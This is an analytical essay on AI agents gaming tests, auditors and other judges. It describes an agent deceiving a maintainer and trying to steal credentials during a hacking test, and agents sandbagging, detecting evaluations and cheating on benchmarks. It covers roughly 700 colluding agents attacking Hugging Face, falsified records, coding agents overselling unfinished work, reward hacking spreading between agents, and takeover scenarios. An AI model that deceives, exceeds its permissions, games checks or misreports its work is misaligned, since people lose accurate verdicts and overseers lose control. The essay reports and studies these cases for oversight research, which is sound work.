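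AISI's instructions are a third possible cause. Semafor points out that the institute was testing the agents' ability to attack computer systems, so in that sense they were doing what it had asked. The replays support this reading to some extent, because an explicit prohibition worked much better than facts about the maintainer. But under Claude's constitution, the model should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive", and that rule still applies to strangers on the internet when the model has been told to break into a simulated network. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told not to deceive people.

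The remaining explanation is misalignment, meaning that the model's own dispositions were at fault. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines all nine runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond the task. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers the behaviour severe and faults the model for overreach and dishonesty. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that helped them complete tasks, whether or not those conclusions were true. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

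These explanations are compatible. The wrong prompt could have made honest approaches look unavailable, and the belief in a simulation could have removed a reason to stop. But the replays suggest that this belief wasn't an innocent mistake, because the model kept justifying it with bad reasons and attacked even when it could say that a real person would get hurt. Misalignment therefore seems to explain much of the behavior, at least for Mythos 5 on hard hacking tasks. Nobody has shown that the same model would deceive a referee or a grant panel.

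### Approval as a means to something else

Mythos 5 sought the maintainer's approval only to get its code merged and so reach the target network. SC Media reports that the agent also tried to steal login details that would have let it merge the change itself. An agent seeking approval for its own sake would have had no reason to do that. The incident is therefore poor evidence of reward-seeking directed at outside judges, and it gives little indication of whether models treat maintainers as a kind of grader.

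It does show that an agent can start manipulating a judge without any such motive. The agent's task was to find a piece of data, and the method it chose happened to require a stranger's approval. An agent told to win a prize would have a more direct reason to seek a favourable verdict, because getting that verdict would be its task. Refusing the change may not stop an agent like the one in July, because it can still target the maintainer's account, her colleagues or the AI tools she uses.

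## Auditors and safety testers

An auditor's verdict can determine whether anyone uses a system at all, whereas a maintainer who refuses a change keeps one piece of code out of one project. The system's developer therefore has a lot to gain from a pass, and so does the agent if it wants to stay in use.

Audits can go wrong in three ways, depending on what the auditor examines and who is gaming her:

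| What the auditor examines | Who games the audit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Work that an agent produced, such as accounts or a compliance report | The agent | The agent records an approval that nobody gave |
| The agent itself | The agent | A model behaves better because it has recognised a safety test |
| The agent itself | The developer | A company trains its model for the topics in a public test and neglects the rest |

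An auditor of an AI agent relies mainly on the agent's behaviour, which may change because she is watching, whereas a financial auditor can check accounts against receipts and bank statements. If the developer is gaming the audit, the model may be behaving normally, and its reasoning would contain no evidence of what the developer is doing.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Car software detected tests long before language models did. Every vehicle sold in the US needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected official emissions tests. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during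 the tests and weakened them in normal driving. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

In this case the developer, Volkswagen, gamed the test, since a car has no stake in its own certificate. The official test could not expose the software because the cars behaved well whenever someone ran the test. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, regulators uncovered the software after independent analysis. In September 2015, a week after its first notice of violation, the EPA announced that it would screen for such defeat devices in future. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

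*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) lists other products that behaved differently under test. Some smartphones speed up during common benchmarks, and HP printers that had accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing began to reject them after an update. People planned these deceptions, but the list also includes one that arose by accident. Researchers evolving digital organisms wanted to avoid ones that reproduced quickly, so they checked reproduction rates in certain episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those episodes and quickly in all the others. They couldn't reason about tests, but selection by a test produced the same result as Volkswagen's software. Retraining a model until it passes an audit could likewise produce one that behaves well only when audited.

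### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested rather than in real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are different. Auditors care most about whether the model acts on it, and this is the hardest of the three to measure.

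Models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on transcripts from a collection of 746, some from tests and some from real use. The models answered up to five questions about where each transcript came from, and its score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. A randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the commercial models, each company's newest did best.

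Some of this may reflect writing style. In a side experiment, every model judged real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be more realistic than real conversations with other models. Li and colleagues also measured only what models can do when asked, not how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models sometimes remark, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, first noticed this in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in perhaps 1–2% of runs. In an experimental OpenAI model, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of training. Covert misbehaviour increased when his team removed remarks about being tested from models' written reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks.

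Other research has found less evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models in its experiments hardly ever mentioned being tested, though it warns that they may notice without saying so. The effect seems real in some models and settings, but its general size is not yet known.

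That uncertainty is already a problem for auditors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned so often that it was being tested that the results would have been unreliable. Declining was honest, but it left those deciding whether to release the model without an assessment. More realistic tests would help, but Hobbhahn worries that any remedy might only make models' awareness of being tested less visible.

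### Deliberate underperformance

A high score usually helps an agent, but in a test for dangerous abilities a low score may earn the favourable verdict. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an example in which Claude 3.7 read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment and planned to give some wrong answers. It then reconsidered, because the situation looked like a test of ethical behaviour, and submitted the correct ones.

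The score was accurate in the end, but only because the model suspected that the test hid a second one. When a model might be sandbagging, its correct answers still show that it has an ability, but its wrong answers may be deliberate. An auditor who wants to certify that a model can't do something dangerous therefore needs to know that it was trying.

### What a clean record proves

Kovařík and colleagues use a simple game to work out how much an auditor learns when a model passes every test. In the game, a company has an AI coding assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned assistant always writes secure code, while a misaligned one has an incentive to plant security flaws. The company runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if the tests reveal no planted flaw, and then uses it 10,000 times.

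Suppose a misaligned assistant plants flaws in a random 1% of tasks, whether or not it is being tested. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record would be excellent evidence of alignment. But if the assistant can always tell a test from real use, it can behave perfectly in every test and plant flaws afterwards, so a clean record would give the company no evidence about whether the assistant is aligned.

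If the assistant can't tell the difference at all, it has to choose a single probability p of planting a flaw in any task. Suppose it values only planted flaws in real use. It will choose p to maximise

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p,

the chance of passing multiplied by the expected number of flaws after release. The best choice is p = 1/1,001. The assistant then passes with a probability of about 37% and plants about ten flaws in 10,000 uses. Realistic tests would catch it most of the time and restrain it the rest of the time.

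Real models probably fall somewhere between these extremes and get a clue now and then. If real use sometimes contains something that no test does, a misaligned assistant may do best to behave well until it sees it. Running more tests wouldn't help, because the assistant would pass them all. If the clues are in the tests instead, the assistant may take their absence as a sign of real use, misbehave, and get caught in a test that happened to contain no clue. So an auditor has to remove suspicious details from her tests and also ask what real use contains that her tests lack.

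The game assumes that the company recognises every planted flaw. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a misaligned assistant could instead do harm that looks like an honest mistake, which even perfectly realistic tests would miss.

### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

An agent can also spoil a test without hiding anything. In June 2026 the evaluator METR tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) reports three estimates, depending on how it treats those attempts:

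| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. If cheating counts as failure, the estimate may be too low, because Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. If cheating counts as success, Sol gets credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. METR adds that its own prompts and the wording of its tasks may have affected how often Sol cheated.

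METR still had to judge whether Sol was dangerous. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. The cheating thus made METR more dependent on OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

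Sol's open misconduct somewhat reassured METR. OpenAI had noticed it and told METR, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A future model with far fewer visible faults might worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection. The UK AI Security Institute faced a similar puzzle with the newest Claude models.

### The Hugging Face incident

The following month, OpenAI ran a benchmark called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, based on Sol and other models, including an unreleased one. Each agent had to exploit a given software flaw and retrieve secret data as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts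 AI models and datasets. OpenAI called METR's count accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Many of the agents that sought contact had tasks that were impossible by mistake. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that within four hours the agents had a trick that produced the required proof for any task. They hesitated to use it because they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the proof. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find records that would show how the scorer worked, and less to find answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the trick would have worked.

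METR also found small falsified entries in about 7% of the agents' records. Where agents explained their interest in altering records, their stated aim was to mislead the scorer, not people.

More than 90% of the agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack joined it. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but they thought the findings would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. Some even took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, which is odd for an agent that wants only a high score for itself, although many of these volunteers had little left to lose. Contact with other cheating agents seems to have influenced them, as with the DeepMind agents that copied one another's false proofs.

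The scorer was a program, but the agents could only guess at its criteria. An agent would also have to guess at a human auditor's criteria, and it might likewise try to find out what she checks.

The three researchers on the investigation spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They couldn't question the unreleased model, the main one involved, and they didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that apart from the redactions it notes, nothing important to its conclusions is missing.

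### Agents that oversell their work

An auditor who examines an agent's work may have to rely on the agent's own account of it. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which measures how often such accounts are misleading. It covers about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own work. Because the sessions were real, the agents had little reason to suspect a test.

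The researchers define overselling as an agent sending messages that would lead a reasonable user to think the work is more complete or better checked than the evidence supports, even though the agent had the information to report accurately. Overselling doesn't have to be intentional. Claude Opus 5 judged each session and marked cases as severe if the conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every case marked as severe.

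| Source of sessions | Sessions judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview its user about a software design and write down the decisions for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. Each time, the agent invented a choice and recorded it as the user's decision. In a much milder case, an agent listed a link in a website's menu as "verified working", although it couldn't log in to see the page.

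The 34.7% includes many mild cases, and a session counts even if the agent later corrected itself. The two sets of sessions differ in users and tasks, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. An LLM judge also can't see the whole codebase, and may have misjudged how much a skipped test mattered.

The agents here misled users, not outside judges. But some claimed that a review had passed before it was complete, or made up a person's approval, and auditors rely on such records. An auditor may be easier to mislead than a user, because she arrives later and didn't watch the work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to financial misconduct, with test scenarios in which frontier models assisted fraud and mislabelled data. Neither study followed agents that keep a real company's accounts, so the rate of false entries in such accounts is unknown.

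### Testing for what the evaluator doesn't know

A developer can game a test even if the model doesn't cheat. The forum writer shash42 points out in *How to game the METR plot* that the topic of every task in METR's time-horizon measure is public. A company that trains on those topics could raise its score, perhaps without meaning to, while its model's other abilities lag behind. Outside evaluators would struggle to prevent this by testing everything that matters, because developers often know of risks and abilities that the evaluators have never thought of.

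Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, argue that an evaluator can do well despite knowing less. In their setup, f(θ) is the score of an AI model θ on task f, and μ(f) is how much that task matters to society, with the weights adding up to 1. The evaluator wants the μ-weighted average score to be high but can test only some of the tasks. It first announces how it will choose tests and calculate the result. The developer then builds whichever model it expects to get the best published score.

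If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tests, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed list can guarantee the best outcome when the evaluator is unaware of some tasks. They suggest that it should instead draw one of its tests at random and keep the whole set secret. The developer then has to guess. Write π(f) for the probability that it gives to task f being the one tested. Its best response is the model with the highest average score weighted by π, and society's loss compared with the best possible model is at most

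4B × TV(μ, π).

B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any task. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that μ and π assign to the same set of tasks.

A developer divides its repair time according to which faults it believes the evaluator will test for, not which ones the evaluator actually tests for. Suppose a model could have three equally important faults, and the evaluator can test for only two of them. The developer has 90 hours for repairs, and each extra hour on a fault helps less than the one before. If the evaluator publishes its two tests, the developer spends 45 hours on each of those faults and none on the third. If the tests are secret and the developer thinks all three faults are equally likely to be tested, it spends 30 hours on each, so the third fault gets repaired even though the evaluator doesn't know it exists.

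This works only if the developer overestimates the evaluator. Suppose the developer suspects the truth and gives the third fault a 10% chance of being tested and the others 45% each. TV is then about 0.23, and the formula allows a loss of up to 0.93B. If TV is above 0.25, the formula guarantees nothing, since no loss can exceed B.

Repetition also weakens the method. A score based on one task is noisy, so an evaluator will want to use several. Using k tasks cuts the variance of the score roughly in proportion to 1/k, but it also shows the developer k tasks in every round. In time the developer learns what the evaluator can test and goes back to specialising. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator can counter this by continually adding tests for what it has missed, based on sources such as users' reports of failures. They simulated random testing using 48 AI models' answers to a large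 set of exam questions, with an evaluator that could test only four of eight underlying skills. Random tests came close to the best possible result if the developer knew about most of the skills and had enough sample tasks to train on. Publishing a fixed set of tests did worse.

New tests arrive slowly in practice. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years. They also acknowledge that outsiders find private tests harder to check, which matters when a verdict can keep a product off the market. The Hugging Face incident, where secrecy about scoring gave the agents a reason to look for the details, suggests another drawback that their model leaves out.

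Their model also assumes that a developer raises a score only by making its product better at the tested task. It therefore covers developers that specialise too narrowly, but not agents that cheat or recognise a test. If the EPA had drawn its emissions tests at random, Volkswagen's cars would still have passed every test that their software could identify.

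## How severe the failure can be

Gaming a judge can do very little damage or a great deal. An invented bug report cost curl's founder part of a day, while Volkswagen's software put hundreds of thousands of polluting cars on American roads. The damage depends mainly on five things:

| What matters | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| The stake of one verdict | A bounty for a bug report | Permission to release a powerful model |
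| How many others rely on it | A paper that nobody cites | A change to software as widely used as curl |
| Whether anyone can reverse it | A maintainer removes the code | A developer has already published a model's weights |
| How long it stays hidden | A student spots malicious code before the maintainer merges it | Regulators miss Volkswagen's software for years |
| Whether many agents fail alike | One agent misreads one rule | Every copy of a popular model makes the same mistake |

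These factors tend to multiply each other. Suppose an agent gets a faulty change into a software library, 100 new users install it every day, and each of them loses $1 a day. After T days the total loss is about 100 × T²/2 dollars, which is $5,000 if someone finds the fault after 10 days and $500,000 if someone finds it after 100. The loss grows a hundredfold because the fault lasts ten times as long and reaches ten times as many people.

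Agents that fail in the same way can overwhelm an institution that could easily handle one failure at a time. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of gaming a test. If they act independently, usually no more than two will game it. If they are copies of one model and all respond to the test in the same way, there is a 1% chance that all 100 will game it, and otherwise none will. The average is one agent in both cases, but a journal that can retract one bad paper may not be able to handle 100 at once.

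By these measures, a wrongly awarded Millennium Prize would be embarrassing but not very dangerous. Other mathematicians might build on the false theorem, but few people's safety depends on the answer, and specialists would keep reading the proof. A gamed safety audit is more worrying, because a dangerous system could then be released to millions of people.

### What gaming does to a verdict's worth

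Gaming also harms people who never come across the gamed work, because it makes every acceptance less informative. Suppose a judge receives 1,000 submissions, of which 100 are sound. She accepts 80% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones, so 80 sound and 45 unsound submissions get through. An accepted submission is then sound with probability 80/125, or 64%. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

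P(sound | accepted) = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·f)

Here, s is the share of submissions that are sound, a is the chance that the judge accepts a sound one, and f is the chance that she accepts an unsound one. Gaming raises f.

| f | Sound submissions accepted | Unsound submissions accepted | Chance that an accepted submission is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 12% | 80 | 108 | 43% |
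| 40% | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| 80% | 80 | 720 | 10% |

If gaming raises f, the share of unsound submissions that are accepted, from 5% to 40%, the chance that an accepted submission is sound falls from 64% to 18%. Even if only one unsound submission in five uses a trick that works 40% of the time, f rises to 12% and the chance falls to 43%. If f reaches 80%, the verdict is worthless, because an accepted submission is no more likely to be sound than one picked at random.

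An f of 40% is realistic for some LLM judges, because most of the strategies in the BadScientist experiment succeeded more often than that. Careful human referees may be much harder to fool.

The damage also depends on how common good work is. If half of all submissions were sound, the same rise in f would lower the chance that an accepted submission is sound from 94% to 67%, so acceptance would still be some evidence of quality. Gaming therefore does the most harm where sound work is rare, such as among claimed solutions to famous problems. An increase in honest but unsound work has a similar effect. If the number of unsound submissions doubled and f stayed at 5%, the chance would fall from 64% to 47%.

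Gaming also hurts honest applicants. Suppose a grant panel has money for 125 projects. Without gaming, it can fund every proposal it accepts, including 80 of the 100 sound ones. When f is 40%, 440 proposals pass, and a panel that picks 125 of them at random will fund only about 23 sound ones.

Cheating can make a passing verdict unreliable, as happened on a security benchmark. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of all passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. The average model passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% honestly, and some models' scores were up to five times too high. An earlier NIST audit had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, another benchmark of hacking tasks. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because NIST counted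 all logs, not only passes, but anyone who relied on the lower one would have trusted such scores far too much.

### From gamed measures to lost control

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made the best-known argument that failures of this kind could end in catastrophe. The first part of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) depends on five premises:

1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, and badly for goals they can't, such as less crime.
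2. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so the measurable goals win out.
3. Companies, police forces and governments increasingly let AI systems pursue those measurable goals.
4. People repair bad measures for a while, but the repairs eventually become too complex for them to design. AI systems then take over the repairs, and they too pursue something measurable.
5. Nobody can easily opt out, because a state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

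If all five hold, the numbers keep improving while people lose the ability to steer what happens. Police forces might lower the number of complaints by suppressing them, and investors might believe they were changing the world because their advisers had misled them. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

The second part is about systems that seek influence. Scoring well is a good way to gain influence, so training could favour these systems without anyone intending it. If people gave more power to systems that seemed nice, they would be rewarding the appearance of niceness. Christiano thinks influence-seeking could well emerge by default, though he doesn't know how often. He worries most about a war or disaster in which many automated systems fail at once and people can no longer recover.

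*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) imagines how audits of AI systems might fail. At first the systems cheat in ways that people notice. A factory colludes with its auditors to report a great quarter when there was no matching revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the city's communications so that everything looks fine. People fix these problems by penalising fraud whenever they discover it, auditing the auditors and installing extra cameras. The AI systems learn to avoid anything that would later look suspicious.

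In a severe failure, the fixes work for years while AI systems build and maintain more and more of the cameras, records and enforcement. Eventually, people can tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons only by asking another AI. The systems for detecting problems then break down, and no report shows it.

Christiano did not present this story as his main forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects, and he guesses that the story lies around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. The world in the story also changes completely in about three years. He would consider the danger much smaller if the change were much slower, since people would have time to solve the problems.

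The first three premises describe trends that are easy to see today, but the claim that repairs will outpace human understanding is much less certain. So far, people have been able to explain the failures they discovered, from DeepMind's flawed grader to Composer's invalid tool calls. But the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents, so people have begun to depend on AI to find out what AI did.

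### Good only where someone checks

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research describes four ways fitness-seekers, AIs that want to do well in training and evaluation, could contribute to a catastrophe. He calls the most immediate one Potemkin work, after the fake villages Prince Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. A pure fitness-seeker tries only where somebody might check, so its work can look excellent even when it is bad.

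Gaming outside judges is especially dangerous in AI safety research. Developers can run experiments to see whether a model's benchmark scores rise, but it is much harder to check whether a safety plan will work on systems that nobody has built yet. The same AI could therefore speed up the development of powerful models while producing safety research that is only superficially convincing. A developer might then give an auditor a safety report that looks thorough but is wrong in the parts the auditor doesn't check.

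Poor work would also slow AI development somewhat, which Mallen acknowledges could help if people used the extra time to do the safety research themselves. He also points out that AIs may do worse on hard-to-check tasks simply because training taught them too little about them. The coding agents that oversold their work in Transluce's study fit either explanation.

In the second mechanism, instability, an AI's goals change after its release. One copy might adopt an ambitious goal by chance, or because its operator gave it a huge or impossible task, and then pass it to other copies through shared notes or messages. Odd traits have spread in a similar way before, as when the chatbot Grok for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X.

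The third is manipulation, in which other AIs or people win over a fitness-seeker by offering it rewards, as in the example of the journal's reviewing agent. The fourth, outcome enforcement, applies only to extremely capable AIs. An AI that wants only a high score might still seize control, because that would be more reliable than trusting people to keep giving it one.

Mallen considers fitness-seekers safer than schemers. They are easy to satisfy, and each tends to care only about its own score, so one would report another for a reward. Many can't wait for a better opportunity to misbehave, so developers are likely to notice early. But a developer under pressure may simply train against the misbehaviour it sees and end up with a model that hides it better. Mallen describes the whole analysis as speculative. Such arguments depend partly on whether small-scale cheating leads to worse conduct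 and whether cheating spreads from one agent to another, and experiments have tested both.

### Cheating that leads to worse conduct

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a language model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning some tricks for cheating on programming tasks. They then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic uses in its own training, where those tricks earned a high reward. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

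The model also reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious people, though its training had never rewarded any of this. As a coding agent, it sometimes tried to sabotage the software it was working on, including code for the researchers' own project. After ordinary safety training based on conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so an auditor who only chatted with it would have missed the misbehavior.

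The researchers then told the model in its training instructions that the shortcut was allowed, a technique they call inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the worse behaviour disappeared. A likely explanation is that a model learns to be the kind of system that defies its developers only when it cheats without permission. Mallen argues that if the instructions call for hacking, the strategies that score best are still compatible with doing what the developer wants. He is unsure how completely inoculation prompting protects a model.

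A model that learned to special-case tests because of a flawed training reward might therefore also become more willing to deceive a referee. However, the experiment didn't include referees, and the researchers had supplied the cheating methods in advance to make sure the model used them.

*supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on examples of fairly harmless cheating also cheated more when cheating required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The paper calls this "some evidence" and notes that the models' awareness of being tested may have affected the results.

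### Cheating that spreads between agents

Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested the second step in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a set of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the problem, and it cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

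In some experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code that showed whether the system had accepted each submission. About 80% of the agents in the study, including those in the following table, used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, plus a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 33% |
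| A record that contained only honest work | 4% |
| A record that contained a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

The sentence about acceptance seems to have caused most of the early cheating. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they worked alone and saw that sentence, while only 4 of 68 cheated when they worked in a team and didn't see it. Many agents apparently took a description of how the system worked as permission to break its rules.

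Seeing one accepted cheat sharply raised the cheating rate in several models. The rate rose from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped others from copying it. An AI reviewer correctly rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record cheated anyway. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note told agents that an audit had reversed an acceptance. Vaid suggests that the record both signalled what the system tolerated and showed agents a method that worked, so rejection would remove the signal but leave the method visible.

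The habit could also carry over to a new task. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing was labelled "accepted". Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but it reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

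Warnings worked much better before the system had approved a cheat than afterwards. In one experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted. This resembles what happened to the DeepMind agents that complained after the grader had approved the false proofs.

All of these agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The agents' weights stayed the same, so each new conversation began with the original model. The training by MacDiarmid and colleagues changed the model's weights, so its effects are more lasting.

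Outside judges also leave a public record of what they accept, including published papers, merged code and winning grant applications. An agent could conclude from that record that a trick is tolerated. But the agents in these experiments could see exactly how a teammate had cheated, whereas a successful fraud usually looks like an honest paper. Visible tricks are more likely to spread, and human authors had already copied one another's hidden instructions for LLM judges.

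### Reasons to expect limited damage

Institutions have survived a lot of gaming. Emissions tests and science remain useful even though car makers have cheated on the tests and scientists have reported only their successful experiments. Several people usually examine important work over several years, and rivals have good reason to look for mistakes. An institution can also change its rules, as curl did. Christiano expects the early stages of his scenario to look much like corporate lobbying and other familiar failures.

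This is reassuring if AI agents game institutions at roughly the speed and scale that people do, but less so if they can try thousands of approaches in a day. Institutions also differ in how much time they have. The Clay Mathematics Institute can wait years before deciding on a proof, but a regulator may have only weeks to judge a new model.

Researchers have also found much of the worst behaviour under unusual conditions. Vaid's agents and many of those behind the Hugging Face attack were given impossible tasks, and the UK AI Security Institute had switched off safety filters. Most users don't create such conditions on purpose, though they sometimes set impossible tasks by mistake.

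Reports from ordinary use are generally milder. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts and uses a language model to rate the harm in each.

| Harm | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Negligible | 40.7% |
| Minor, recoverable | 38.1% |
| Significant, with a real cost to recover | 17.1% |
| Severe, meaning irreversible or critical | 3.4% |

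The remaining 0.7% had no rating. Only 6.0% of the reports concerned reward hacking, and the most common complaint was that an agent had done more than its user wanted. Nobody verified the reports. People may be more likely to post about dramatic failures, which would make agents look worse than they are. But the collection can't include failures that users never noticed, such as a successfully gamed verdict.

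The same bias affects the argument that human judges caught the worst cases. A student did recognise the malicious code in the July attack, but we don't know what share of serious attempts judges catch. Ten known cases would mean ten in total if judges catch every attempt, or about 100 if they catch one in ten. The known cases therefore show that people can catch such attempts, but not that they usually do.

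### Falling cheating rates

There is also evidence that the newest models cheat less. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described models from several developers exploiting scoring bugs despite showing awareness that users wouldn't want this. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five frontier models in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute still cheated.

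In early December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published test results that included much lower rates. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

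| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Some of these differences suggest progress over time, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. But Gray Swan mainly compares models that were available at about the same time, and the rates vary far more between developers than general improvement would explain. The margins of error are also wide. Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate of 4.1%, for example, could be anything from 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private tests to AI developers.

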